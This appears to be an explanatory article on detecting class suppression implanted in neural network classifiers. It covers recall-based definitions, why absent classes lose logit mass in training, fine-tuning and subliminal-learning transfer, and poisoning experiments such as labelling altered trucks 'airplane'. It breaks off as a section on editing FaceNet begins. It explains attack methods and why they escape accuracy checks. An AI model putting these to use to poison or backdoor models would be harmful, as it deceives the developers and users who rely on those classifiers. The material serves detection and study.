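# Detecting implanted class suppression in neural network classifiers

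## What class suppression is

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called classes. An email filter sorts messages into spam and normal mail, and an image classifier may choose among ten or a thousand kinds of object. Class suppression is a change that makes a classifier stop predicting one class while it predicts the others much as before. The change can come from tampered training data, altered training software or direct edits to the finished model. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) introduced the usual name for the suppressed class, the victim class. The paper gives the example of a military image classifier that works normally except that it no longer recognises missiles.

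### From an input to a label

The classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with constants called weights. A training algorithm runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels.

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a survey, divide a trained network into two parts. The feature extractor turns the input into a list of numbers, its features. The classification layers turn the features into one score per class. In a common design the final step is a single last layer, which holds a row of weights w_k and one further number b_k, the bias, for each class k. The score, or logit, of class k is

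z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where h is the list of features and the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results". A function called softmax then converts the K logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The label is the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

Suppose a photograph of a cat produces logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "ship". Softmax gives about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the label is "cat". If someone lowers the bias for "cat" by 3, the logits become 1, 2 and 1, and the label becomes "dog" although the features have not changed. Raising the biases for both "dog" and "ship" by 3 would have the same effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A model can therefore stop predicting a class without giving it very low scores, as long as some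 other class scores at least slightly higher on every input.

### Accuracy, recall and precision

*Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) uses the standard measures of accuracy, recall and precision. Accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model labels correctly. The recall of a class is the share of that class's examples that the model labels correctly. The precision of a class is the share of inputs the model assigns to that class that belong to it. Suppression is by definition a loss of recall. If the model never predicts the victim class, that class's precision is undefined because the calculation would divide by zero. An undefined precision in a test report is therefore a sign that a class is missing from the model's predictions.

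### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack on machine learning in which an adversary controls part of the training data. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Either attack can implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a small patch of pixels, a pair of glasses in a photograph of a face, or a colour filter over the whole image.

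An attacker usually adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen target class. The network then learns to give the target label to images with the trigger. Gao and colleagues measure the result with two numbers. Clean data accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which should match that of an untampered model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, which is often close to 100%.

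A suppressed class is one that the model predicts too rarely. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) notes that most of the literature concerns attacks with one target class. Most detectors therefore look for a class that the model predicts too readily.

### An exact definition

Whether a class counts as suppressed depends on what one compares the model with, on which inputs, and by how much its recall has fallen. Take a suspect model f, a reference model g that is presumably clean, a victim class v, and a condition C that an input may or may not meet. Write R_k(f, C) for the recall of model f on class k, measured only on inputs that meet C. Then f suppresses v by δ, within a margin ε, if

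R_v(g, C) − R_v(f, C) ≥ δ

and, for every other class k,

R_k(g, C) − R_k(f, C) ≤ ε.

For always-on suppression, C covers every input. For triggered suppression, C is the presence of the trigger. Triggered suppression also requires that no class, including v, lose more than ε on inputs without the trigger.

The margin limits only losses, because other classes can gain. If a model is changed only by lowering its logit for "cat", every dog it used to label correctly still gets the right label, and some dogs it used to label as cats now get the right label too. The recall of "dog" therefore cannot fall, but its precision usually will, because the model now labels some cats as dogs.

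Zhao and Lao's own measure, the change-from-target rate, is the share of a class's images that the model gets wrong because of the attack, compared with the same model before the attack. In one of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the victim class was "truck". Its recall fell by 51 points, while no other class lost more than 5.3 points. "Airplane", the label they had given the poisoned trucks, gained 7 points. This counts as suppression for δ = 50 points and ε = 6 points but not for δ = 90 points, so a claim that a model "suppresses" a class means little without both values.

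Zhao and Lao had the ideal reference, the model before the attack. An inspector more often has to use a separately trained model, and two unattacked training runs never give exactly the same results. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, five ordinary runs on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, averaged 60.9% accuracy, and the best reached 61.9%. Recall on a single class is measured on far fewer test images than overall accuracy, so it varies more from run to run, and δ has to be larger than that variation.

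### Two classes and many classes

With only two classes, suppressing one is the same as targeting the other. If a malware classifier does not label a file "malicious", it labels it "benign", so a trigger that cuts recall on malicious files to R has an attack success rate of 1 − R for "benign" on those files. The label depends only on the logit difference z_1 − z_2, so lowering z_1 has the same effect on the label as raising z_2 by the same amount. Findings about ordinary backdoors in two-class models therefore apply directly to class suppression.

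With more classes, the equivalence fails because the classifier can assign the victim's lost inputs to any of the K − 1 other labels. It may assign them all to one label or spread them over many.

| Change to the model | Inputs affected | Label they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on suppression | All inputs of the victim class | Any other class or classes |
| Triggered suppression | Victim-class inputs with the trigger | Any other class or classes |
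| Ordinary backdoor, class-agnostic | Inputs of every class with the trigger | The target class |
| Ordinary backdoor, class-specific | Inputs of chosen source classes with the trigger | The target class |

A class-agnostic backdoor is not class suppression, because the trigger ruins recall on every class except the target and so violates the margin ε. A class-specific backdoor with a single source class is a special case of class suppression in which all the suppressed inputs are assigned to the same class. The margin still needs to be checked in this case, because a backdoor meant for one source class can also cause triggered images from other classes to be misclassified, which *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors* calls "collateral damage".

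Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, showed how widely a backdoor can scatter predicted labels. They wanted dataset owners to recognise models trained on their data without giving anyone a trigger that forces a chosen answer, so they gave the triggered training images random labels. They measured the spread as the entropy of the labels predicted for triggered images within each true class, averaged over the data, which is zero when all triggered images of a class get the same label. On CIFAR-10, a standard targeted backdoor scored 0 and theirs scored 2.25. Ten equally likely labels would score 2.30 if the entropy uses natural logarithms, so the spread was nearly even.

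Their trigger disturbs all classes, so this is related to class suppression but not an instance of it. It does show that a trigger can reliably push inputs away from their correct label without pushing them towards any particular one. If inputs from a suppressed class scatter in the same way, searching for an over-predicted class would reveal little. With ten equally common classes, each of the other nine would gain about one extra prediction per hundred inputs, and with a thousand classes, each would gain about one per million.

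### How overall accuracy hides a missing class

Overall accuracy is the average of the class recalls, with each class weighted by its share of the test data. If class v makes up a share s of the data and its recall drops from R to R′ while nothing else changes, accuracy falls by s × (R − R′).

If a classifier has ten equally common classes, each with 95% recall, reducing one class's recall to zero lowers accuracy by 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 points, to 85.5%. A developer who knows what accuracy to expect would notice that. With 100 classes, the drop is 0.95 points, and with 1,000 it is about 0.1 point, which is smaller than the ordinary difference between two training runs. The number of classes matters only because it affects the suppressed class's share of the examples, s. In a two-class filter for forbidden images, where one upload in a hundred is forbidden, a model that lets all the forbidden images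 through can still be 99% accurate.

Measured results follow the formula closely. Yuan and colleagues tampered with dropout, a routine training step that sets randomly chosen internal values to zero, so that the network received almost no information about one class. On CIFAR-10, recall on that class fell from 84.5% to zero. The formula predicts a loss of 8.45 points in overall accuracy, which fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. On CIFAR-100, the class's recall fell from 80.2% to zero. The predicted loss was 0.8 points, and overall accuracy fell from 60.9% to 59.7%. A table of recall by class would reveal the attack, but Yuan and colleagues warn that developers who look only at overall accuracy may miss it.

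Such a table does not expose triggered suppression, because the losses in overall accuracy and in the victim class's recall are further multiplied by the share of the victim's test examples that contain the trigger. For a secret and unusual trigger, this share is normally zero, which makes both losses zero. Gao and colleagues make the same point about ordinary backdoors, which testing on held-out clean data cannot reveal.

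### What an inspector may have

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about a system, and the same categories work for inspectors. In NIST's terms, white-box access means full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. Black-box access means little more than the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box access covers the cases in between, such as having the weights but not the training data.

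At a minimum, an inspector can see the model's outputs. Some services return a full list of probabilities, and others return only a label. Li and colleagues assume that a dataset owner examining someone else's model can see the probabilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, also work without the weights or the training data, but they use a few clean example images.

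An inspector who has labelled examples of the suspected class can measure its recall by counting how many the model classifies correctly. An inspector who has examples of every class except the victim can confirm that the rest of the model works, but learns nothing about the victim's recall. With access to the weights, an inspector can read the last layer's row and bias for each class, even without examples of that class, and can compute the features of any input.

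An inspector needs a reference model to establish that recall on a class has fallen, as the definition requires. Without one, the inspector can establish only that recall is low. The training data can show whether the class was missing, rare or mislabelled, but clean data do not rule out implanted suppression. In Yuan and colleagues' attack, the training data were authentic and only the dropout step was corrupt.

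### Suppression does not prove intent

Recall differs between classes in ordinary models too. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found the lowest accuracies on CIFAR-10 for "cat" and "dog", probably because the two share so many features. The pattern was much the same across different models, which suggests that it comes from the data. Test labels can also cause such differences. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) estimates that many images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fit several labels equally well. It puts the best possible accuracy for "desktop computer" at about 30%, assuming unbiased labelling. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports labelling errors in the same collection, as well as classes that look balanced but contain subclasses of very unequal size.

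A good reference model rules out such causes. If cats are hard for every model trained on the data, the reference also has low recall on them, and the difference between the two models stays small. But the reference can't rule out an innocent cause that affects only the suspect model. That model's developer may have had few examples of the class, or may have updated the model on data that contained none, which can suppress the class unintentionally. Yuan and colleagues approximated a shortage of examples by blanking out only part of the signal from one class during training. When they blanked out 70% or more, recall on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 never returned to normal. On MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, recall nearly recovered even at 90%.

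Features that act like triggers can also arise without tampering. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, point out that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", even though nobody has altered the training data. They argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes an implanted trigger from a naturally occurring feature. *EX-RAY* (2021) proposes a method for telling the two apart, partly because they need different repairs. It found implanted backdoors easier to remove. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), on models that analyse program code, acknowledges that the boundary between legitimate features and natural backdoors is not always clear in practice. All of this work concerns features that make a label more likely. A modest inference is that ordinary training can also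 produce features that make a label less likely, such as a background against which a certain animal never appeared.

Even proof that the training process was faulty may not show whether anyone intended the fault. Yuan and colleagues note that a faulty dropout routine is enough to cause the damage, even if the server running it is not malicious. A deliberate attacker could also tell an auditor that the values were dropped at random. Tests and measurements on a model can establish that it suppresses a class, and sometimes by what mechanism. Evidence of who caused the suppression, and whether they meant to, has to come from the code that trained the model, the logs, and the people who had access to both.

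## How training on other classes suppresses a class

Training can suppress an absent class, one that has an output in the model but no examples in the data, even when every example is genuine and correctly labelled. Poisoning attacks on a victim class use mislabelled or altered examples, which an inspector might find in the data. Suppressing an absent class requires no such examples, because ordinary training updates cause the suppression.

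### The gradient on an absent class

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss. For one example with correct label y, the loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises. Differentiating gives

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

where the target t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Gradient descent, the standard training method, multiplies each gradient by a small constant, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the parameter concerned. The correct class has the gradient p_y − 1, which is negative, so its logit rises. Every other class has the gradient p_k, which is positive, so its logit falls.

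An absent class is never the correct answer, so every training example pushes its logit down. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) points out that the push on a wrong class disappears only when its probability is exactly zero. Softmax never produces an exact zero, except through rounding. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that the push on each wrong class is proportional to its probability.

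The bias b_k is added directly to the logit, so its gradient is also p_k − t_k. Averaged over the training data, this gradient equals the mean probability the model gives class k minus the share of examples labeled k. For an ordinary class, the bias settles where the two terms are equal. An absent class has a share of zero, and no finite bias brings its mean probability to zero, so its bias keeps falling as long as training continues.

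### A worked example

Suppose a model has three classes and its only parameters are biases, all 0, so each class has probability 1/3. The training data contain equal numbers of examples of classes 1 and 2 and none of class 3. With a learning rate of 1, one update on the averaged gradient gives the following.

| Bias | Gradient, class 1 example | Gradient, class 2 example | Average | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
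| b_1 | −2/3 | +1/3 | −1/6 | +1/6 |
| b_2 | +1/3 | −2/3 | −1/6 | +1/6 |
| b_3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 |

The probability of class 3 is now

p_3 = exp(−1/3) / (2 exp(1/6) + exp(−1/3)) ≈ 0.233

It has fallen from 0.333 in one step. Two thirds of the new gap between the logits comes from the fall in b_3, and one third from the rise in the other two biases.

Each further step lowers p_3 by less, because the push on b_3 equals p_3 and shrinks with it. The second step brings p_3 to 0.176 and the third to 0.141. After 100 steps p_3 is about 0.7%, and after 1,000 steps about 0.07%. Training ten times as long divides the probability by roughly ten but widens the gap between the logits by only about 2.3.

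In a real network, an image of the absent class starts with some lead over the nearest rival class, and its label changes once the gap exceeds that lead. At the rate in this example, an image with a lead of 1 changes label at the third step, while an image with a lead of 6 keeps its label for more than 500 steps. A short round of training on other classes should therefore change the labels of a class's doubtful images, while its clearest images should change only after much longer training. Some optimisers weaken this protection. The widely used Adam, for example, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a shrinking gradient does not necessarily produce a smaller step.

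### What weights and features add

For a class's row of weights in the last layer, the gradient is

∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − t_k) h

Each training example thus moves the correct class's row towards its own features h and moves every other row away from them. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes how a single misclassified example moves several rows in this coordinated way. Every example moves the row of an absent class v away from that example's features.

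Suppose one training example has features h_i, and consider how the resulting update to the last layer affects a different input with features h′. The absent class's logit on that input changes by

Δz_v(h′) = −η p_v (h_i · h′ + 1)

where p_v is the probability the model gave class v on the training example. The 1 is the contribution of the bias, and h_i · h′ is the contribution of the weights. In many networks the last hidden layer replaces negative values with zero. All features are then zero or positive, h_i · h′ cannot be negative, and the weights can only deepen the fall. With h_i = (1, 2, 0) and h′ = (2, 1, 1), for example, h_i · h′ is 4, so the weights lower the logit four times as much as the bias does.

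The formula also implies that some classes suppress the absent class more than others, because both p_v and h_i · h′ tend to be larger when the training example resembles the absent class. If trucks are absent, photographs of cars should suppress "truck" more than photographs of frogs do.

Training also changes the earlier layers. Gradient descent moves an example's features towards the correct class's weight row and away from the others, including the absent class's. Since all classes share these layers, the features of the absent class's images also shift, in a direction that the formula for the last layer does not determine. The derivation therefore shows that the absent class's bias falls under plain gradient descent, but not that its logit falls on every image.

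Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026), in *Beyond Class Marginals*, make the same reservation. They studied models that learn from a stream of new examples while replaying a few stored old ones. In the method they analysed, a class missing from both the new and the replayed examples receives a bias gradient equal to the sum of its predicted probabilities over the replayed examples, which is always positive. In their measurements, biases dropped more for classes that were absent longer. They add that two common training techniques complicate this account: momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero.

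Their work also shows that a class can be absent for a long time by chance. With 200 classes and eight replayed examples per step, random drawing replayed each class about every 25 steps on average, but the longest wait in 3,000 steps was 263. Replaying every class once before repeating any of them reduced the longest wait to 49 steps. In the main experiments, this schedule raised final accuracy by 0.72 to 1.67 percentage points. But those experiments used a last layer without biases, so the falling bias cannot directly account for the gain.

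### A digit missing from training

In the classic demonstration, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The teacher had trained on all 60,000 training images of the MNIST digits, but the student's training images included no 3s.

The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3, so its recall on 3s was 87%. Hinton and colleagues traced most of these errors to a bias for "3" that was much too low. When they increased the bias by 3.5, total errors fell to 109 and errors on 3s fell to 14, for a recall of 98.6%. Raising a logit by 3.5 multiplies the odds of its class by about 33, so the student now mislabeled some other digits as 3s, and errors on the other nine digits rose from 73 to 95.

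Hinton and colleagues also tried a harsher version in which they trained the student only on 7s and 8s, leaving out the other eight digits. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong. Lowering the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 cut the error rate to 13.2%. In both experiments they picked the correction that worked best on the test images, so the corrected error rates are somewhat optimistic.

The student's targets t_k were the teacher's probabilities instead of zeros and ones, so the student could learn the shape of a 3 from other digits. A 5 that looks a little like a 3 has a small positive target for "3", and that target can push the logit for "3" up. With ordinary labels, the target for "3" would have been zero on every other digit. The experiment shows that a low bias can hide a class that the rest of the network handles well, but it does not show that a network trained on ordinary labels without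 3s would learn the shape of a 3.

A small later reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, found the same pattern in a single training run. Raising one bias by 2.7 increased recall on 3s from 91.9% to 97.8% and overall accuracy from 97.8% to 98.1%. The project chose the increase that made the mean probability of "3" match the digit's 10.2% share of the full training set, a balance that an ordinary class reaches during training. It did not tune the increase on test results.

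### Fine-tuning on half of the classes

Fine-tuning means training a trained model further, usually on new and more specialised data. If the new data cover only some of the classes the model was originally trained on, the rest become absent classes. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) investigated which part of the model fine-tuning damages in this case, using ordinary labels.

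They used three groups of image data:

- ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S contain artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes and sketches of 1,000. The researchers fine-tuned on half of the classes in each.
- VTAB is a collection of varied recognition tasks. They used eight of its datasets, again with half of the classes.
- Office-Home shows 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles. They trained a model on one style and fine-tuned it on 30 of the classes in another.

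After fine-tuning on ImageNet-S, a standard network's accuracy on the absent classes fell from 23.4% to 5.3%. When Mai and colleagues restricted its predictions to the absent classes, accuracy on the same images was 29.6% before fine-tuning and 55.2% after. The model had become better at telling the absent classes apart, but it almost always gave some fine-tuning class a higher logit than any of them. Fine-tuning also improved the features, which the researchers tested without the last layer by assigning each image to the class with the nearest average features. Averaged over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, accuracy on absent classes in this test rose from 32.5% to 50.5%. Deliberate unlearning, which aims to remove a class, may affect the features differently.

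If low logits are the main problem, adding the same constant γ to the logits of all absent classes should make the classifier predict those classes again. The researchers estimated γ in two ways that require no examples of absent classes.

The average logit gap uses only the fine-tuned model and its training data. For each training example, it subtracts the mean logit of the absent classes from the mean logit of the fine-tuning classes, excluding the correct one. The average of these differences is γ. The method assumes that incorrect classes should get similar logits in both groups, which was roughly true of the model before fine-tuning.

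Pseudo cross-validation chooses γ by simulating the problem on the available classes. Mai and colleagues treated some of these classes as absent, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and looked for the γ that balanced accuracy between the two groups on held-out images. They repeated this with three different splits and applied the resulting γ to the real fine-tuned model. The method therefore also requires the original model.

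The table gives accuracy in percent, first on the fine-tuning classes and then on the absent classes, with all classes available as answers.

| Model | ImageNet-R and -S | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 / 23.8 | 59.3 / 57.4 | 61.8 / 65.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3 / 3.5 | 86.4 / 39.1 | 88.3 / 22.4 |
| With γ from the average logit gap | 80.3 / 30.5 | 85.3 / 48.2 | 87.7 / 44.9 |
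| With γ from pseudo cross-validation | 60.1 / 54.0 | 47.1 / 67.8 | 82.3 / 63.1 |
| With γ chosen on the test data | 73.6 / 47.6 | 75.6 / 62.8 | 79.1 / 66.9 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 81.3 | 81.2 / 82.9 |

Setting γ to the average logit gap lowers accuracy on the fine-tuning classes by about one point or less. It raises the absent classes above their original accuracy on the ImageNet sets and restores about half of their lost accuracy on the other two groups. Pseudo cross-validation restores more but can choose too large a γ. On VTAB, it pushed accuracy on the fine-tuning classes below its level before fine-tuning. Even when γ is chosen on the test data, accuracy on the absent classes stays well below that of a model fine-tuned with examples of them, so adding a constant recovers old knowledge without making up for the missing training.

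One constant works for many absent classes because the same examples push all of them down and never up. Their rows therefore move in nearly the same direction and keep their positions relative to one another. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, the relations among the absent classes' rows scored 0.998 or more after fine-tuning, compared with 0.969 to 0.979 for the fine-tuning classes.

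The rows of the fine-tuning classes had grown much longer, so the researchers also tested whether row length explains the low logits, using a last layer in which every row has the same length. Absent-class accuracy rose from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet sets and from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home. The angle between rows and features must therefore matter as well. This fits the derivation, in which the rows of absent classes turn away from the features of the training examples.

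Fine-tuning with the last layer frozen produced worse features for absent classes than full fine-tuning did. On Office-Home, accuracy on absent classes in the nearest-average test was 69.5% with the last layer frozen, compared with 75.8% after full fine-tuning and 73.7% before any fine-tuning. Mai and colleagues hypothesize that the features got worse because training with fixed rows can lower the absent logits only by changing the features. If they are right, an unchanged last layer is not evidence that training on other classes has left a class unaffected.

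Suppression varied widely with dataset and architecture. Absent-class accuracy fell from 20.3% to 1.2% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in VTAB, but only from 70.4% to 69.1% on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. On ImageNet-S, a vision transformer lost less than 3 points, whereas the standard network had lost 18. The findings held across settings of plain gradient descent, but with Adam and similar optimisers they held only at small learning rates.

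These experiments study class suppression directly, but unlike in an implanted case, about half of the classes were absent from the fine-tuning data, which also had a new visual style. Applying the results to a single victim class is therefore an inference, though the gradient is the same. An inspector would also have to know which class to correct, because both estimates of γ require a list of the absent classes.

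### Learning from a teacher's other outputs

A student can also inherit suppression from its teacher. If a teacher gives the victim class a low probability even on the victim's own images, then a student trained to copy those probabilities has low targets for that class. Removing the victim's output from the copied data may not prevent this, because in experiments on subliminal learning, students picked up abilities or habits from teacher outputs that appeared unrelated to them.

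In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated an experiment that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. The network has ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three extra outputs that don't correspond to any class. A teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. A student with the same initial weights then trains on images of random noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. Over 100 repetitions, the students classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

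A short calculation shows why this is possible. Let Δθ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the extra outputs change with each weight. Near the shared starting point, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about JΔθ. A gradient step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔθ. The inner product of that step with Δθ is |JΔθ|², which is never negative, so the student moves partly towards the teacher. The weights that move include some that also determine the digit outputs.

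Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, followed the effect through to the digit logits. In the simplest case, where teacher and student each take one step, the student's logits on a digit image change by approximately

Δz ≈ η η_T M Mᵀ (t − p)

where η and η_T are the two learning rates. The last factor, t − p, is the direction in which the teacher's own training pushed the logits. The matrix M combines the weights of the digit outputs, the weights of the extra outputs, and a "kernel". The kernel measures how strongly a weight update that changes the features of a noise image also changes the features of a digit image. A matrix multiplied by its own transpose can stretch or shrink a direction but never reverse it, so the student's step cannot work against the teacher's training. If the two networks start from different weights, the two factors are no longer transposes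 of each other and the guarantee is lost.

Their experiments on a small MNIST network match this account. The student reached 75.2% accuracy when it shared a starting point with the teacher, but only 9.5%, no better than guessing, when it did not. Training only the shared layers gave 73.1%, while training only the weights of the extra outputs gave 8.4%, so the transfer happened through the shared layers. Accuracy rose steeply as the number of extra outputs grew from one to about five or ten, then levelled off. Random noise also worked better than real digit images, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise affecting a wider range of features.

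The one-step argument does not by itself show what happens over thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora measured the cosine similarity between the student's updates and the updates that would have improved its digit classification. It averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the part of each update that agreed with the digit-improving update, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The transfer in this network therefore required weak agreement that persisted over many steps.

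Neither study tested a suppressed class. If the teacher's training lacked class v, the v component of t − p is −p_v, so the student's step could also lower the logit for v. But the guarantee applies to the logit vector as a whole, and individual logits can move in the opposite direction.

### A confusion between clothes, passed on through digits

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, came closer to inherited suppression. They trained networks to classify both MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST's small pictures of clothing, with ten outputs for each task, one per class. They made a poisoned teacher by training a clean network further with the labels "trouser" and "sandal" swapped and the digit labels correct. They then trained a student, starting from the same clean network, to match the teacher's ten digit logits on digit images alone.

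The researchers measured the share of trouser and sandal test images that a network gave the swapped label. A clean network's share is zero because the two classes look nothing alike. In a small conventional network with four hidden units, the student's share was on average 41% of its teacher's. The figure was 95% in simulated quantum neural networks, which process the image as the state of ten quantum bits, and about zero in small convolutional networks, the standard design for images. Adding hidden units to the four-unit network reduced the transfer.

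The swap suppresses two classes, each in favour of the other, so it is closely related to single-class suppression. The students that inherited it could no longer label trousers correctly, even though they had not trained on any pictures of clothing. An audit of their training data would have found only digits and the teacher's logits for them. But the near-zero result for convolutional networks suggests that this route is a small risk for common image classifiers, at least when the teacher's visible outputs belong to a separate task.

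Zhang and Chen attribute the differences to how much of the harmful change in the teacher's weights shows up in the digit logits. They estimated this fraction at 0.73 for the quantum network, 0.11 for the four-unit network and roughly zero for the convolutional ones. These estimates rank the designs correctly, but 0.11 is well below the four-unit network's 41% transfer. The estimates treat the network as linear around the starting point, which becomes less accurate as the teacher moves away. Transfer also dropped when the teacher had moved very far, even if the teacher's own confusion was strong.

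### Where the explanations differ

Researchers agree that a shared starting point matters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that this also holds for language models. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, had it produce lists of numbers, and trained a student model on those lists. When both were copies of the same model, the student named cats in 67.7% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 2.0%. When the student was a smaller or larger model from the same family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

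The mechanism is less settled. Blank and colleagues attribute the effect in language models to a single direction, a "steering vector", that the instruction adds to the teacher's internal values and that the student learns to add to its own. They tested a similar idea on the MNIST network by letting the student change only its biases, which amounts to adding fixed vectors to its internal values. Digit accuracy stayed near 10%, and they do not explain the effect in small networks of this kind. Li and colleagues propose their kernel account for both kinds of network, but their derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent produces subliminal learning in the MNIST network, but in the language models that Blank and colleagues trained, only an adaptive optimiser such as Adam transferred the preference. They suggest that a few parameters with very large gradients mask the weak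 signal unless the optimiser rescales them.

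## Experiments that implant class suppression

In the fine-tuning experiments, models stopped predicting some classes as a side effect of ordinary training. Other researchers have suppressed a class, a person or a kind of object on purpose. Because they know exactly what they changed, their experiments show how far the target's recall can fall without harming the other classes, and what the model outputs instead. That output determines whether a search for an over-predicted class can find the suppression.

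### Trucks labelled as airplanes

Zhao and Lao's truck experiment is a direct test of always-on suppression through poisoned data. They started with a network that already classified CIFAR-10 with 81% accuracy and trained it further on 1,000 images, some of them poisoned. In what they call the error-specific attack, the other classes should keep their accuracy while the poisoned images D_p make the loss on the victim class as large as possible. In simplified form, the attacker's problem is

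maximise L(θ*, victim-class images) over D_p

where θ* stands for the weights after training on the clean images and D_p together.

Scoring even one candidate for D_p takes a full round of training, so an exact search is impractical. Zhao and Lao instead used the original model's gradients to alter each image separately, strengthening the features that the model associates with trucks. They then labeled the altered trucks "airplane". They kept the correct labels on poisoned images of the other nine classes, which helped preserve the model's behavior on those classes.

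Such pictures do so much damage because the loss gradient on a wrong class's logit equals the model's current probability for that class. If the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.99 on a picture labelled "airplane", the gradient on the "truck" logit is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

Zhao and Lao compared their altered truck images with unaltered truck images that carried the false label. In both cases, half of the 1,000 training images belonged to the poisoned set. The table gives the change-from-target rate, in points of lost recall, for "truck" and for the other class that lost the most. A class's rate cannot exceed its recall before the attack.

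| Learning rate | False labels only: truck | Worst other class | Altered trucks: truck | Worst other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 27.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.00001 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 51.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.00004 | 25.5 | 4.2 | 66.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.0001 | 41.3 | 3.2 | 65.9 | 3.3 |

At the two smallest learning rates, altering the images made the attack about six times as effective. At the largest, the advantage was less than twofold, so false labels alone can cause substantial suppression when training steps are large enough. However, the false labels must be limited to the victim class. When the researchers falsified the labels of all poisoned images at a learning rate of 0.00001, "truck" lost 18 points but "deer" lost 33.

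None of these runs removed the class completely. If "truck" began near the model's average accuracy of 81%, the model still labelled about one truck in seven correctly after the strongest attack. The effect depended heavily on the amount of poisoned data. Accuracy on "truck" fell by 51 percentage points when half of the images were poisoned, but by only 8 when a tenth were. It fell by 5 when half were poisoned but there were only 100 images in total.

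Zhao and Lao report how much recall each class lost, but not which labels the model gave the trucks it misclassified. It probably labeled most of them "airplane", since every poisoned truck carried that label. Recall on real airplanes also rose by 7 points, which suggests that the model had begun to use the label more freely. If so, an inspector who counted predictions on a balanced test set would find too few trucks and too many airplanes.

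The attack also worked on ImageNet, against a standard network, ResNet-50, that started at 74.9% accuracy. Adding 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones lowered accuracy on the victim class by 62 percentage points. Accuracy on most other classes changed little, but Zhao and Lao found those classes harder to protect than on CIFAR-10. They suspect this is because the features of one class are difficult to separate from those of 999 others.

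The MNIST experiments tested only the opposite attack, in which the model gives nearly every image the same label, so they are not evidence about suppression. Training on a single altered 6 labeled "4" raised the error rate from about 1% to 85.5%.

An attacker might also suppress a class by training on every class except the victim. Zhao and Lao consider this inefficient when data are scarce and learning rates small, because it would take many more images and passes over them. The absent-class gradient supports their view. If the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.001 on a picture of a frog, that picture lowers the "truck" bias about a thousandth as much as a confidently recognised truck with a false label does. The method can still work, however, as Mai and colleagues' fine-tuning severely suppressed absent classes without any false labels.

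### A person whom a face-recognition model cannot match

Editing a trained model directly, without further training, can also produce always-on suppression. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) edited the last layer of the face-recognition network FaceNet so that it failed to recognise chosen people in ordinary photographs.

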